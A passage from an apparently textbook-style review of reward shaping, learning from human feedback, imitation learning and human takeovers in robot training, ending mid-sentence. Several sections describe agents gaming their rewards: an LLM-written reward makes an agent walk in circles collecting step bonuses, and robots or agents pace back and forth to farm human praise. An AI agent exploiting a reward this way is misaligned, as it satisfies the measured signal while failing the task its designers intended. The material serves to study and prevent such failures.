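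### Shaping rewards written by language and vision models

Writing a good potential takes some knowledge of the task, and designers have begun to use language models for this. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each of 13 tasks and had it write the shaping reward as a short program. These rewards didn't have to take the potential form, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In a second version, the agent trained briefly on the model's reward, software checked the results for signs of trouble, and the model revised its program, up to three times. The table gives final success rates on five of the grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

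| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, after revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Search a corridor for a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Pass a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Cross four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

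Shaping helped most when the task had clear stages that the agent almost never completed by chance. On the last two tasks, every kind of shaping, including the kind people wrote, did worse than no shaping.

The most damaging mistake was the same as in the bicycle example. One program for the key-and-door task gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting rewards and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Other programs used the wrong numbers for the agent's actions or tried to read information that the environment didn't provide. These errors disappeared when the instructions described every action and every available field.

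Better instructions, rather than the revisions themselves, explain much of the jump from 58.3% to 97.6%. The revising model also received a list of common mistakes, which the model with one attempt did not. When Wang and colleagues removed the list and the diagnoses, leaving only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on the corridor task. With the list restored but still no diagnoses, it was 87.6% and 70.7%. They then gave the one-attempt version the same instructions and tested three models on both tasks. None of the six differences between one attempt and revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, reached 84.2% on the corridor task with its first program.

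Müller and Kudenko also use a model's judgement, but convert it into a potential, so its errors can't change the best policy. A small vision-language model is given two pictures of the robot's surroundings and a one-sentence goal, and picks the picture closer to the goal. A second program learns a score from these choices and maps it to between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for that step is still positive after the bonus formula subtracts the potential.

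The vision model often chose the wrong picture. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, its choices were right between 48% and 75% of the time, while always picking the same side would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks it chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever the pictures showed. The agent still learned faster than with the task reward alone. At pressing a button, where the labels were 59% accurate, it also learned faster than with a detailed reward that people had designed. When the learned score was used directly as an extra reward, the agent could settle on a poor policy, and on three tasks the score interfered with learning. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a labeller that was always wrong. Learning was slow at first, but the agent still learned to maximise the true reward. Each main result rests on only five training runs, so the exact speeds are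 uncertain.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes that a language model break the task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The method uses this score as a potential, and the paper offers a proof that even a badly wrong score leaves the best policy unchanged. But the formula scores the states before and after a step against the same subgoal, so the terms cancel only until the subgoal changes. An agent that finishes one subgoal with a score near 1 and starts the next with a score near 0 keeps a bonus of about 1. If the language model can set the same subgoal again, the agent could collect that bonus repeatedly. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would fix this. The paper's numerical check doesn't reveal the problem because it uses a three-state task in which the subgoal never changes.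 Its pilot in a larger environment ran with the shaping switched off to save computing time, so it gives no evidence about whether the shaping speeds up learning.

### How experts design rewards

Human experts make many of the same mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to write a reward for an agent in a small grid. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, but it became thirsty at random and then had to go back to the water. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and just four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

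The available algorithms could learn the task from the plain measure of success, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the real task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the experts had written a reward for the wrong task.

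One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Like this participant, 83% of the experts ranked the situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A potential-based reward would have avoided the error, because it adds points once when the agent stops being thirsty and subtracts them when it becomes thirsty again.

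Trial and error also led participants to choose rewards that suited particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. This is a single toy task, and one hour is less time than a real project would allow. But real tasks require designers to set far more than four numbers, and designers can seldom compute the best policy to check whether the reward is right.

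### Checks for a designer

1. Add up the bonus around some short loops, beginning with standing still and with one step out and back. With γ = 1, every loop should total zero. With a lower γ, a loop of L steps that starts in state s should total (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is usually tiny. The bonus that ruined the cup robot totals 3 for a step out and back.

2. List every way a run can stop, including accidents and the time limit, and check that the potential is zero there. Then compare the bonus for the step into an accident with the bonus for a good step. If the accident pays more, expect more accidents early in training. Raising all the other potentials by a constant reduces that payment, but it also reduces what the agent earns for reaching the goal.

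3. Build a version of the task small enough to solve exactly, and compare the best policies with and without the bonus. Include the most awkward layouts, since many of the experts' rewards failed only when the food and water were far apart.

4. During training, record success separately from reward. Wang and colleagues flag a reward as suspicious when the average shaped return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. These thresholds suit their grid tasks and can still raise false alarms. On running tasks with no defined success, the alarm went off every time, and the language model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

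5. Train without the bonus as well, and repeat both versions several times. The walkable-path potential failed in three of ten runs on the wall grid, so a designer who tried it once would have had a 70% chance of noticing nothing.

6. Repeat the comparison with another algorithm or discount factor before reusing the reward elsewhere. If the bonus helps with only one setup, it belongs to that setup and shouldn't become part of the task's definition.

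## Approving and disapproving while the agent learns

Many people who couldn't write a shaping reward can still watch an agent and tell whether it is doing well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave people two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The trainers taught agents either to play Tetris or to drive a weak car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. The agents learned only from the key presses, not from the task's own score. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program, and nobody told them how the agent learned. The Tetris trainers had about ten minutes to practice and fifteen for the real session.

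To use a key press, the software has to settle which action the trainer was reacting to, and what the press means.

### Matching a press to an action

A Tetris agent makes less than one decision per second about where to put a piece, so a trainer can judge each decision separately. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so by the time the trainer presses a key, the agent has already taken another action.

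Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for each press among recent steps. The designer chooses a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay, and the credit for a step is the probability that the delay reaches back to that step:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the time the step lasted, counting back from the press

For the car, every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from the agent's action to the person's press was treated as equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies the same method to recorded spoken feedback, but models the delay with a gamma distribution, which has a peak and a long tail.

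MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. When the trainer pressed a button, the software credited the action from six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds, and gave progressively less credit to the steps before it. For an ordinary press, the credit halved about every half second. Credit from a separate button, worth 4 points, took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use it to reward a whole sequence of actions.

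### Three meanings of the same button

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's signal. If h is the signal and Ĥ(s, a) is the prediction for action a in state s, the update in its simplest form is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

The agent then picks the action with the highest prediction. When nobody presses a key, the agent changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The actual program predicts from features of the state, so a judgement about one Tetris position carries over to similar ones.

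TAMER looks like Q-learning without the term for future value. Knox and Stone left that term out because an attentive trainer has thought about the consequences before pressing the key. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this choice as a discount factor of 0. Two surveys by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues classify TAMER's signal differently: *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) calls it a reward, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls it a value. Both descriptions fit because, with a discount factor of 0, an action's value is just its immediate reward.

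The nine Tetris trainers got their agents to clear an average of 66 lines by the third game. The most similar method, which also learned after every move, needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Algorithms that search over whole policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but took thousands of games. With the car, agents taught by nineteen trainers beat a standard algorithm for about the first five runs, and then a well-tuned version of it caught up. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

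A trainer doesn't have to be good at the task. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with a later version of TAMER, which used a deep neural network, played an Atari bowling game better than the people who trained them.

The second method is Advise, which counts "right" and "wrong" labels. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, designed it on the assumption that the trainer knows the right action but that some labels come out wrong. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action. Judging by its own labels alone, the probability that the action is right is

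P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. With C = 0.8, every "right" multiplies the odds by 4 and every "wrong" divides them by 4. If only one action can be right in each state, a label for one action is also evidence about the others, and the weight of action a becomes

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent multiplies these weights by its own policy's probabilities and rescales the results, so a few labels strongly affect its choices while it is unsure and affect them less once experience has made it confident.

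Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a scale where 0 means no gain over learning without feedback. When every action received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When half the actions were labeled and 80% of those labels were correct, Advise was ahead in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.05, but slightly behind in Pac-Man, by 0.13 to 0.17. The designer also has to guess C, the probability that a label is correct. When the true value was 0.8, a guess of 0.55 made the labels almost useless. A guess of 1 sped up learning in these tests, but when labels are rare, it can make the agent follow a mistaken label permanently.

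MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, treats the trainer's signal f as the action's advantage over what the agent usually does, and uses it in place of the algorithm's own estimate:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and the gradient ∇π is the direction to change them to make the action more likely. Approval moves the policy in that direction, and disapproval moves it the other way. An advantage depends on the current policy, so the same action can deserve approval if the agent used to do worse and disapproval if it used to do better. Once the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop praising the agent for it.

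Suppose the cup robot reaches a square where it can either pass the laptop or turn aside, and so far it has done each half the time. It passes the laptop, the owner presses "bad", and the software credits the press to the correct step. Let "bad" count as −1, with α = 0.5 and C = 0.8. The COACH robot stores a preference for each action and turns them into probabilities with exponentials, as in the earlier choice formula.

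| Method | What "bad" means | What changes | Chance of passing the laptop next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The trainer scores this action at −1 | The prediction for passing falls from 0 to −0.5, and the one for turning aside stays at 0 | 0% |
| Advise | This is probably the wrong action | The odds of passing fall from 1:1 to 1:4 | 20% |
| COACH | This is worse than what the robot usually does | The preference for passing falls by 0.25, and the one for turning aside rises by 0.25 | 38% |

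All three robots become less likely to pass the laptop, but a robot with a firm habit would respond very differently. If experience has made it 99% likely to pass, a single "bad" lowers that to 96% under Advise and to only 98.99% under COACH. COACH scales each update by the policy's gradient, which is close to zero when the policy is nearly certain, so a trainer may struggle to correct a firm habit. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predicted this weakness in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* but did not test it. Their own method adds the feedback directly to the preference, which would lower the chance to 98.4% in this example. MacGlashan and colleagues used a similar variant on their robot.

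### Praise as part of the reward

Adding the trainer's signal to the task reward is simpler and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but it can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the owner says "good" whenever the cup robot steps toward the table, adding 4 points, and "bad" whenever it steps back, subtracting 1. After the step penalties, each back-and-forth pair of steps earns 1 point, so the robot can again earn more points by pacing than by delivering the coffee.

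The owner judged every step correctly, but a person's reactions, unlike potential-based bonuses, need not cancel around a loop. Griffith and colleagues saw this problem in the agents whose reward included the feedback. When feedback was rare or often wrong, these agents could get stuck in endless loops in Frogger, so the researchers had to keep the feedback reward small. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached.

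TAMER avoids such loops because it never adds up future signals. But *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* also describes a later variant with a discount factor close to 1, which plans for the largest total of predicted human signals. A loop that yields net positive signals can again be the best plan for that variant.

COACH can have the same problem when it spreads credit over many earlier steps. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out that the original COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can settle on a policy that gives distant results too much weight. They prove that a corrected version converges whether the trainer's signal is the task's immediate reward, an advantage, or a label of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. However, the proof for labels sums approval over an endless run. If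 the labels stop when the coffee arrives, four correct steps earn about 3.4 in discounted approval at γ = 0.9, while pacing forever earns about 5.3.

### How people use praise and punishment

Human trainers usually create loops that earn an agent more reward than punishment. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to several treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that follows the path and returns through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20, so a dog that maximized its total reward should have kept repeating the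 loop.

The participants thought dogs cared about treats, and when asked, 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. But they seem to have meant their feedback as comments on each move. Seventeen of them rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another seventeen rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could also earn rewards by pacing along the path. Only one person gave feedback that would suit a learner trying to maximize its total reward.

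In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve, to perform perfectly on days six and seven, and to walk the loop on day eight. Twenty-four people still gave the loop a positive total, with an average of +0.67. People praised correct steps less as the days passed, but their feedback on those steps stayed positive even when the dog made no mistakes.

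In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) extended this work with experiments in which people trained real learning programs. Some programs treated the feedback as reward to collect, and others treated it as evidence about what the trainer wanted. In all the experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports a similar result for punishment between people. Participants expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

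These findings count against adding praise to the reward, but they don't fully support TAMER or Advise either. Both methods assume that an action deserves the same response whatever the agent did before, and the shrinking praise suggests otherwise. Fatigue could also explain the decline, so MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. Their participants also trained a virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds the dog was bad (it crossed those squares), alright (it took a needlessly long route) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the long route. The table gives the average response to the first step of that round, from −50 to +50.

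| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't, as COACH assumes. But individual responses varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 20 in each group. COACH's assumption also isn't exact, because it implies that praise should fall to zero once an action has become routine, and Ho's participants kept praising.

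MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many quick presses of the approval button, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When a robot trained with TAMER saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer approved once, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large signal for staying, and the smaller signal from a single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any approval makes the approved action more likely.

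COACH also learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. The test favoured COACH, though, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for. It doesn't show how well COACH would learn from the owner of a new household robot.

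Trainers also differ in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions, others mostly punished mistakes, and others hardly responded. In another experiment, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them the agent would take it as approval, or as disapproval. The agent learned well only if it interpreted silence the same way. Since no method suits every trainer, designers should at least tell people how the agent will interpret a press and how it will interpret silence.

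### Rating a whole run

A trainer can also rate a whole run after it ends, for instance as bad, neutral or good. This removes the need to match each press to a moment in the run, but the software has to work out which steps led to the rating. It does this by learning a reward model, so the ratings guide the agent indirectly.

An earlier method divides the range of possible returns into one band per rating and trains the reward model to put every run near the middle of its band. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove that this can exclude the trainer's true reward, since runs with the same rating needn't have returns in the middle of a band. Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. It draws one run from each rating class, predicts their returns, ranks them from 0 upward, and compares each rank R with the person's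 rating c:

L = (1/n) Σ (R − c)²

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the learning algorithm no direction in which to improve. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks that change gradually with the predicted returns.

Suppose the cup robot's owner rates a spill 0, the short route 1 and the long route 2. A reward model that gives the laptop no weight (w = 0) ranks the short route above the long one, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The loss falls to zero once w is above 2, so these ratings, like a pairwise comparison, aren't enough to work out that the owner's w is 5. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put differently rated runs in the right order. Random errors do limited harm because the model fits the average rating a run would receive, but a consistent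 bias that reversed the order of the averages would make the model rank runs incorrectly.

In most of their experiments, software simulated the ratings by sorting runs into classes by their true return. For tests with a fixed set of runs, the researchers drew equally from each class. Eight people then rated video clips of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, a simulated one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. Raters could choose how many classes to use, add a class when they saw something worse than before, and skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers trained the reward models on 100 ratings per person and task.

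The human ratings were much messier than the simulated ones. People used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes contained a single clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, which the simulated rater would have rated the same. Even so, R4 clearly outperformed the earlier method, with average final returns of −28 versus −45 on the reaching task and 1,410 versus 724 on the hopping task. On the reaching task, agents trained from human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained from simulated ones.

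Kharyal and colleagues suggest that people may notice qualities that the true return leaves out. The experiment can't distinguish such judgments from mistakes because it measures success by the true return, so an agent that learned a rater's real preferences could score lower as a result. The raters also weren't typical novices, since seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI and all of them received written guidance on which behaviours were better. Their reported workload averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three participants didn't fill in that survey.

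## Demonstrating the task and taking over when the agent errs

A person who can do the task can demonstrate it to the robot instead of rating the robot's attempts. An algorithm can use a recording of the demonstration in three ways.

| Use | What the algorithm does | Direct or indirect | Needs a task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trains the policy to predict the person's action in each state | Direct | No |
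| Inferring a reward | Looks for a reward that would explain the demonstration, then trains a policy on it | Indirect | No |
| Seeding reinforcement learning | Adds the demonstration to the agent's stored experience and favours the demonstrated actions | Direct | Yes |

### Copying the actions

Copying is usually called behaviour cloning. The algorithm splits the recording into pairs of a state and the person's action in that state, and trains the policy to predict the action from the state. This can fail because the robot's own actions determine which states it reaches next. Suppose the cup robot's owner demonstrates the long route twenty times, always down the middle of the counter. If the robot then makes a small steering error and drifts toward the laptop, it reaches a position that no demonstration covers, so its next action may also be wrong and take it further off the route.

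Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is about ε, and in the worst case every later step is also a mistake. The expected number of mistakes is then about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly half of T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1%, that comes to about 5 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 for a robot that recovers at once, and about 19 in 200 steps.

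Their remedy, DAgger, collects labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. The robot runs that policy while the expert labels each state it visits with the action they would have taken there.
3. The algorithm adds the labels to everything collected so far, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

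When the cup robot drifts toward the laptop, the owner labels that position "back to the left", so the next policy has an example of how to recover. The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the robot's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts perfectly afterwards. If a wrong step takes at most three steps to undo, u is 3 and the bound grows in proportion to T. But if a wrong step can spill the coffee, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

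Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which a person demonstrated the steering. A policy that simply copied the person didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off the track. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it often got stuck right up against one. DAgger's policies got into the same position during training and learned to get out.

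More recent theory blames copying itself less. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study a version that penalises the policy by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each of the expert's actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most about

R log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the range of the total return. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows only linearly with the task's length. If the total is capped, the shortfall doesn't depend on length. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions about the candidate policies, labelling the states the learner visits can't improve on copying. The shortfall grows quadratically again when the expert acts partly at random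 and every step earns reward, or when the learner needs a separate policy for each step.

The result also assumes that one of the candidate policies is the expert's own, which is a strong assumption when the expert is a person. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained a network to copy a person playing Atari games. In most games, it couldn't reproduce all the person's choices even on the recordings it had trained on, possibly because the person used information that the network didn't receive. The kart game's steering program was a simple linear formula, so it probably couldn't reproduce all its driver's choices either. Labelling the states the robot reaches is still worth the expert's time in such cases.

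### Inferring a reward from the demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The standard model of the demonstrator is the maximum-entropy model, in which a person seeks a high return but also gets a bonus for keeping their choices random. It gives

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ], with V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

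V is a softened maximum of the Q-values that approaches the true maximum as β grows. The algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. If actions have deterministic results and γ = 1, multiplying the step probabilities gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(βG), which is the earlier choice formula applied to whole trajectories.

For the cup robot, the long route returns 4 and the short one 6 − w, so the odds of the owner choosing the long route are exp(β(w − 2)) to 1. A demonstration from a perfectly reliable owner shows only that w is at least 2, so w = 3 and w = 300 would produce the same recording. The robot can learn more from an owner who makes mistakes. With β = 1, that owner would take the long route 73% of the time if w were 3 and 95% if it were 5, so the robot could estimate w from many demonstrations. But it would have to know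 β, because the same 73% would mean w = 4 if β were 0.5. Even if it knew β, it couldn't tell w = 30 from w = 300, since the owner would almost never take the short route in either case.

Some changes to the reward cannot be detected from demonstrations, however many the owner gives in the same kitchen. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues these changes. One is adding a potential-based bonus, which lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state equally and so cancels out of the policy formula. This is also why such bonuses are safe for shaping.

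Demonstrations can't show how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes either. Suppose the coffee spills on one in ten steps beside the laptop. A loss of 50 for each spill and a loss of 5 for every such step are equal on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the owner later buys a cup with a lid, the detour is still worth taking under the per-step loss but not under the per-spill loss. And if the demonstrator always chooses the best action, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the demonstrations.

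A reward can therefore reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and still be useless elsewhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. With β = 1, every state's value is zero and the policy formula returns the person's own probabilities. The paper also proves that this reward ranks policies correctly as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. But the reward only restates the behaviour and contains nothing about why the owner avoided the laptop. The designer can single out one reward by fixing some value in advance, such as a reward of zero for standing still, but that information comes from the designer, not the demonstration.

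The ambiguity does no harm in the original kitchen, but it can matter in a new one. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen where the detour adds 20 steps, and it knows only that w lies between 2 and 300. Going past the laptop could lose as much as 280 points relative to the detour, while taking the detour could lose at most 18 relative to going past the laptop. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is the detour. The 18 points also measure how much the robot still needs to find out. The owner could narrow the range by demonstrating in kitchens with longer detours, by comparing routes, or by answering a robot that explains which feature it hasn't learned.

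### Starting reinforcement learning from demonstrations

If the task already has a reward, a demonstration can save the agent from having to find it by chance. Hester and colleagues added demonstrations to deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. A person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times. The agent kept these recordings permanently in its replay buffer, the store of past steps it learns from, while new experience replaced its own older steps.

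The agent first trained for 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone, then began to play. Hester and colleagues combined four losses:

J = J₁ + λ₁ J₁₀ + λ₂ J_E + λ₃ J_reg

J₁ is the usual Q-learning error over one step, and J₁₀ is the same error over ten steps, which carries a reward back to earlier actions faster. J_reg keeps the network's weights small so that it doesn't memorise a few recordings. J_E applies only to demonstrated steps and raises the person's action above the alternatives:

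J_E = max [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_person)

The margin m is 0 for the person's own action and 0.8 for any other. If the network assigns 0.5 to the demonstrated action and 0.2 to another, the loss is (0.2 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.5, and it falls to zero once the demonstrated action's value is 0.8 higher than the other's. The network has no data about actions the person never tried, so without this term some of them would have high values by accident. Q-learning takes the maximum over actions, so it would spread those values to other states.

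Hester and colleagues also gave demonstrated steps a bonus that made the agent more likely to sample them for training. On the hardest games, the agent used the demonstrations more often as training went on, because it reached new screens where they were relevant.

Over the first million steps, the agent beat the same kind of learner trained without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent eventually beat the person's best run on 14 games, while pure copying did worse than the person on every game. Loading the recordings into the buffer without the margin term worked much worse in the two games where Hester and colleagues compared the methods.

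The demonstrations influence the agent throughout training, which can create a conflict if the person knows something that the reward leaves out. At the cup robot's fork, the written reward pushes the agent to rate the short route two points above the long one, while the margin term pushes it to rate the demonstrated long route 0.8 above the short one. The weights on the losses determine which route it ends up preferring. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a later system that avoids relying on a written score by training the same kind of agent on a learned reward model.

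### How a takeover becomes training data

DAgger needs an expert to label every step of the robot's run. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person instead watches and takes the controls when they think it necessary. The software records each state, the action the robot executed, what happened next, and who was in control. The policy then learns to copy what the person did while in control.

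*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces several later lines of work from there. Some systems give corrected segments extra weight in imitation learning. RLIF penalizes what the agent did just before the takeover. HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of the corrected steps. These systems would therefore learn different things if the owner grabbed the cup robot's arm one step short of the laptop and steered it around.

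| System | What it does with the takeover | What the cup robot learns | Direct or indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the person's actions | Turn aside at this spot | Direct |
| RLIF | Penalises the steps before the takeover | Don't get into this position | Indirect |
| HIL-SERL | Stores the corrected steps and learns from the task reward | What the detour earns under the written reward | Neither |

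### When people take over, and how well they do it

Many algorithms assume that people step in when the robot takes a bad action and then act correctly. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers judged each action against the value function of a well-trained agent.

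The robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Takeovers instead followed a stretch of steps in which the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen. People seem to step in when progress stalls, so a method that treats the last action as the mistake will often pick the wrong one. People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations and didn't reliably improve the robot's situation. Some corrections followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Copying both strategies can leave the robot with a mixture of the two.

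Takeovers are especially clumsy on a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026) describes an operator who sees through a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot's whole body and both hands by moving their own. At takeover, the operator's pose doesn't quite match the robot's, the robot is already close to failure, and the operator can't feel what its hands are touching. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back, or take time to adjust to the robot's position. An algorithm that copies the whole takeover trains the robot to do the same.

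In both robot projects, copying people made the policy worse. In ROVE's experiments, HG-DAgger did worse than the policy it started from on both tasks, and the resulting robot often hesitated. Zhao and colleagues used DAgger to improve a policy that could already insert a phone charger 90% of the time, and success fell to 63.3%. Copying doesn't always hurt, though. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that, with the simulated robot, HG-DAgger learned something from real people's takeovers, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time.

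### Using takeovers without copying them

Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a small bonus for each step taken under human control, which encourages it to explore where the person led it. An ordinary learner would also credit that bonus to the steps before the takeover, so the cup robot would learn to approach the laptop to cause a takeover. To prevent this, they train two value estimates. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first to estimate all later reward, so earlier steps get no credit for the bonus. The bonus fades as takeovers become rare. They also train the policy to copy the corrections, but with a low weight of about 0.1.

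They used the method to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Compared with a version without the bonus, the two-armed robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials rather than none, and finished a pouring task in 70% of ten trials rather than 30%.

BEE, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026, uses corrections to limit the policy instead. It leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small second policy to adjust the model's proposed movements. From past takeovers, a separate program predicts how a person would correct each proposal, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension of movement, such as a joint. The adjusted action a must then satisfy

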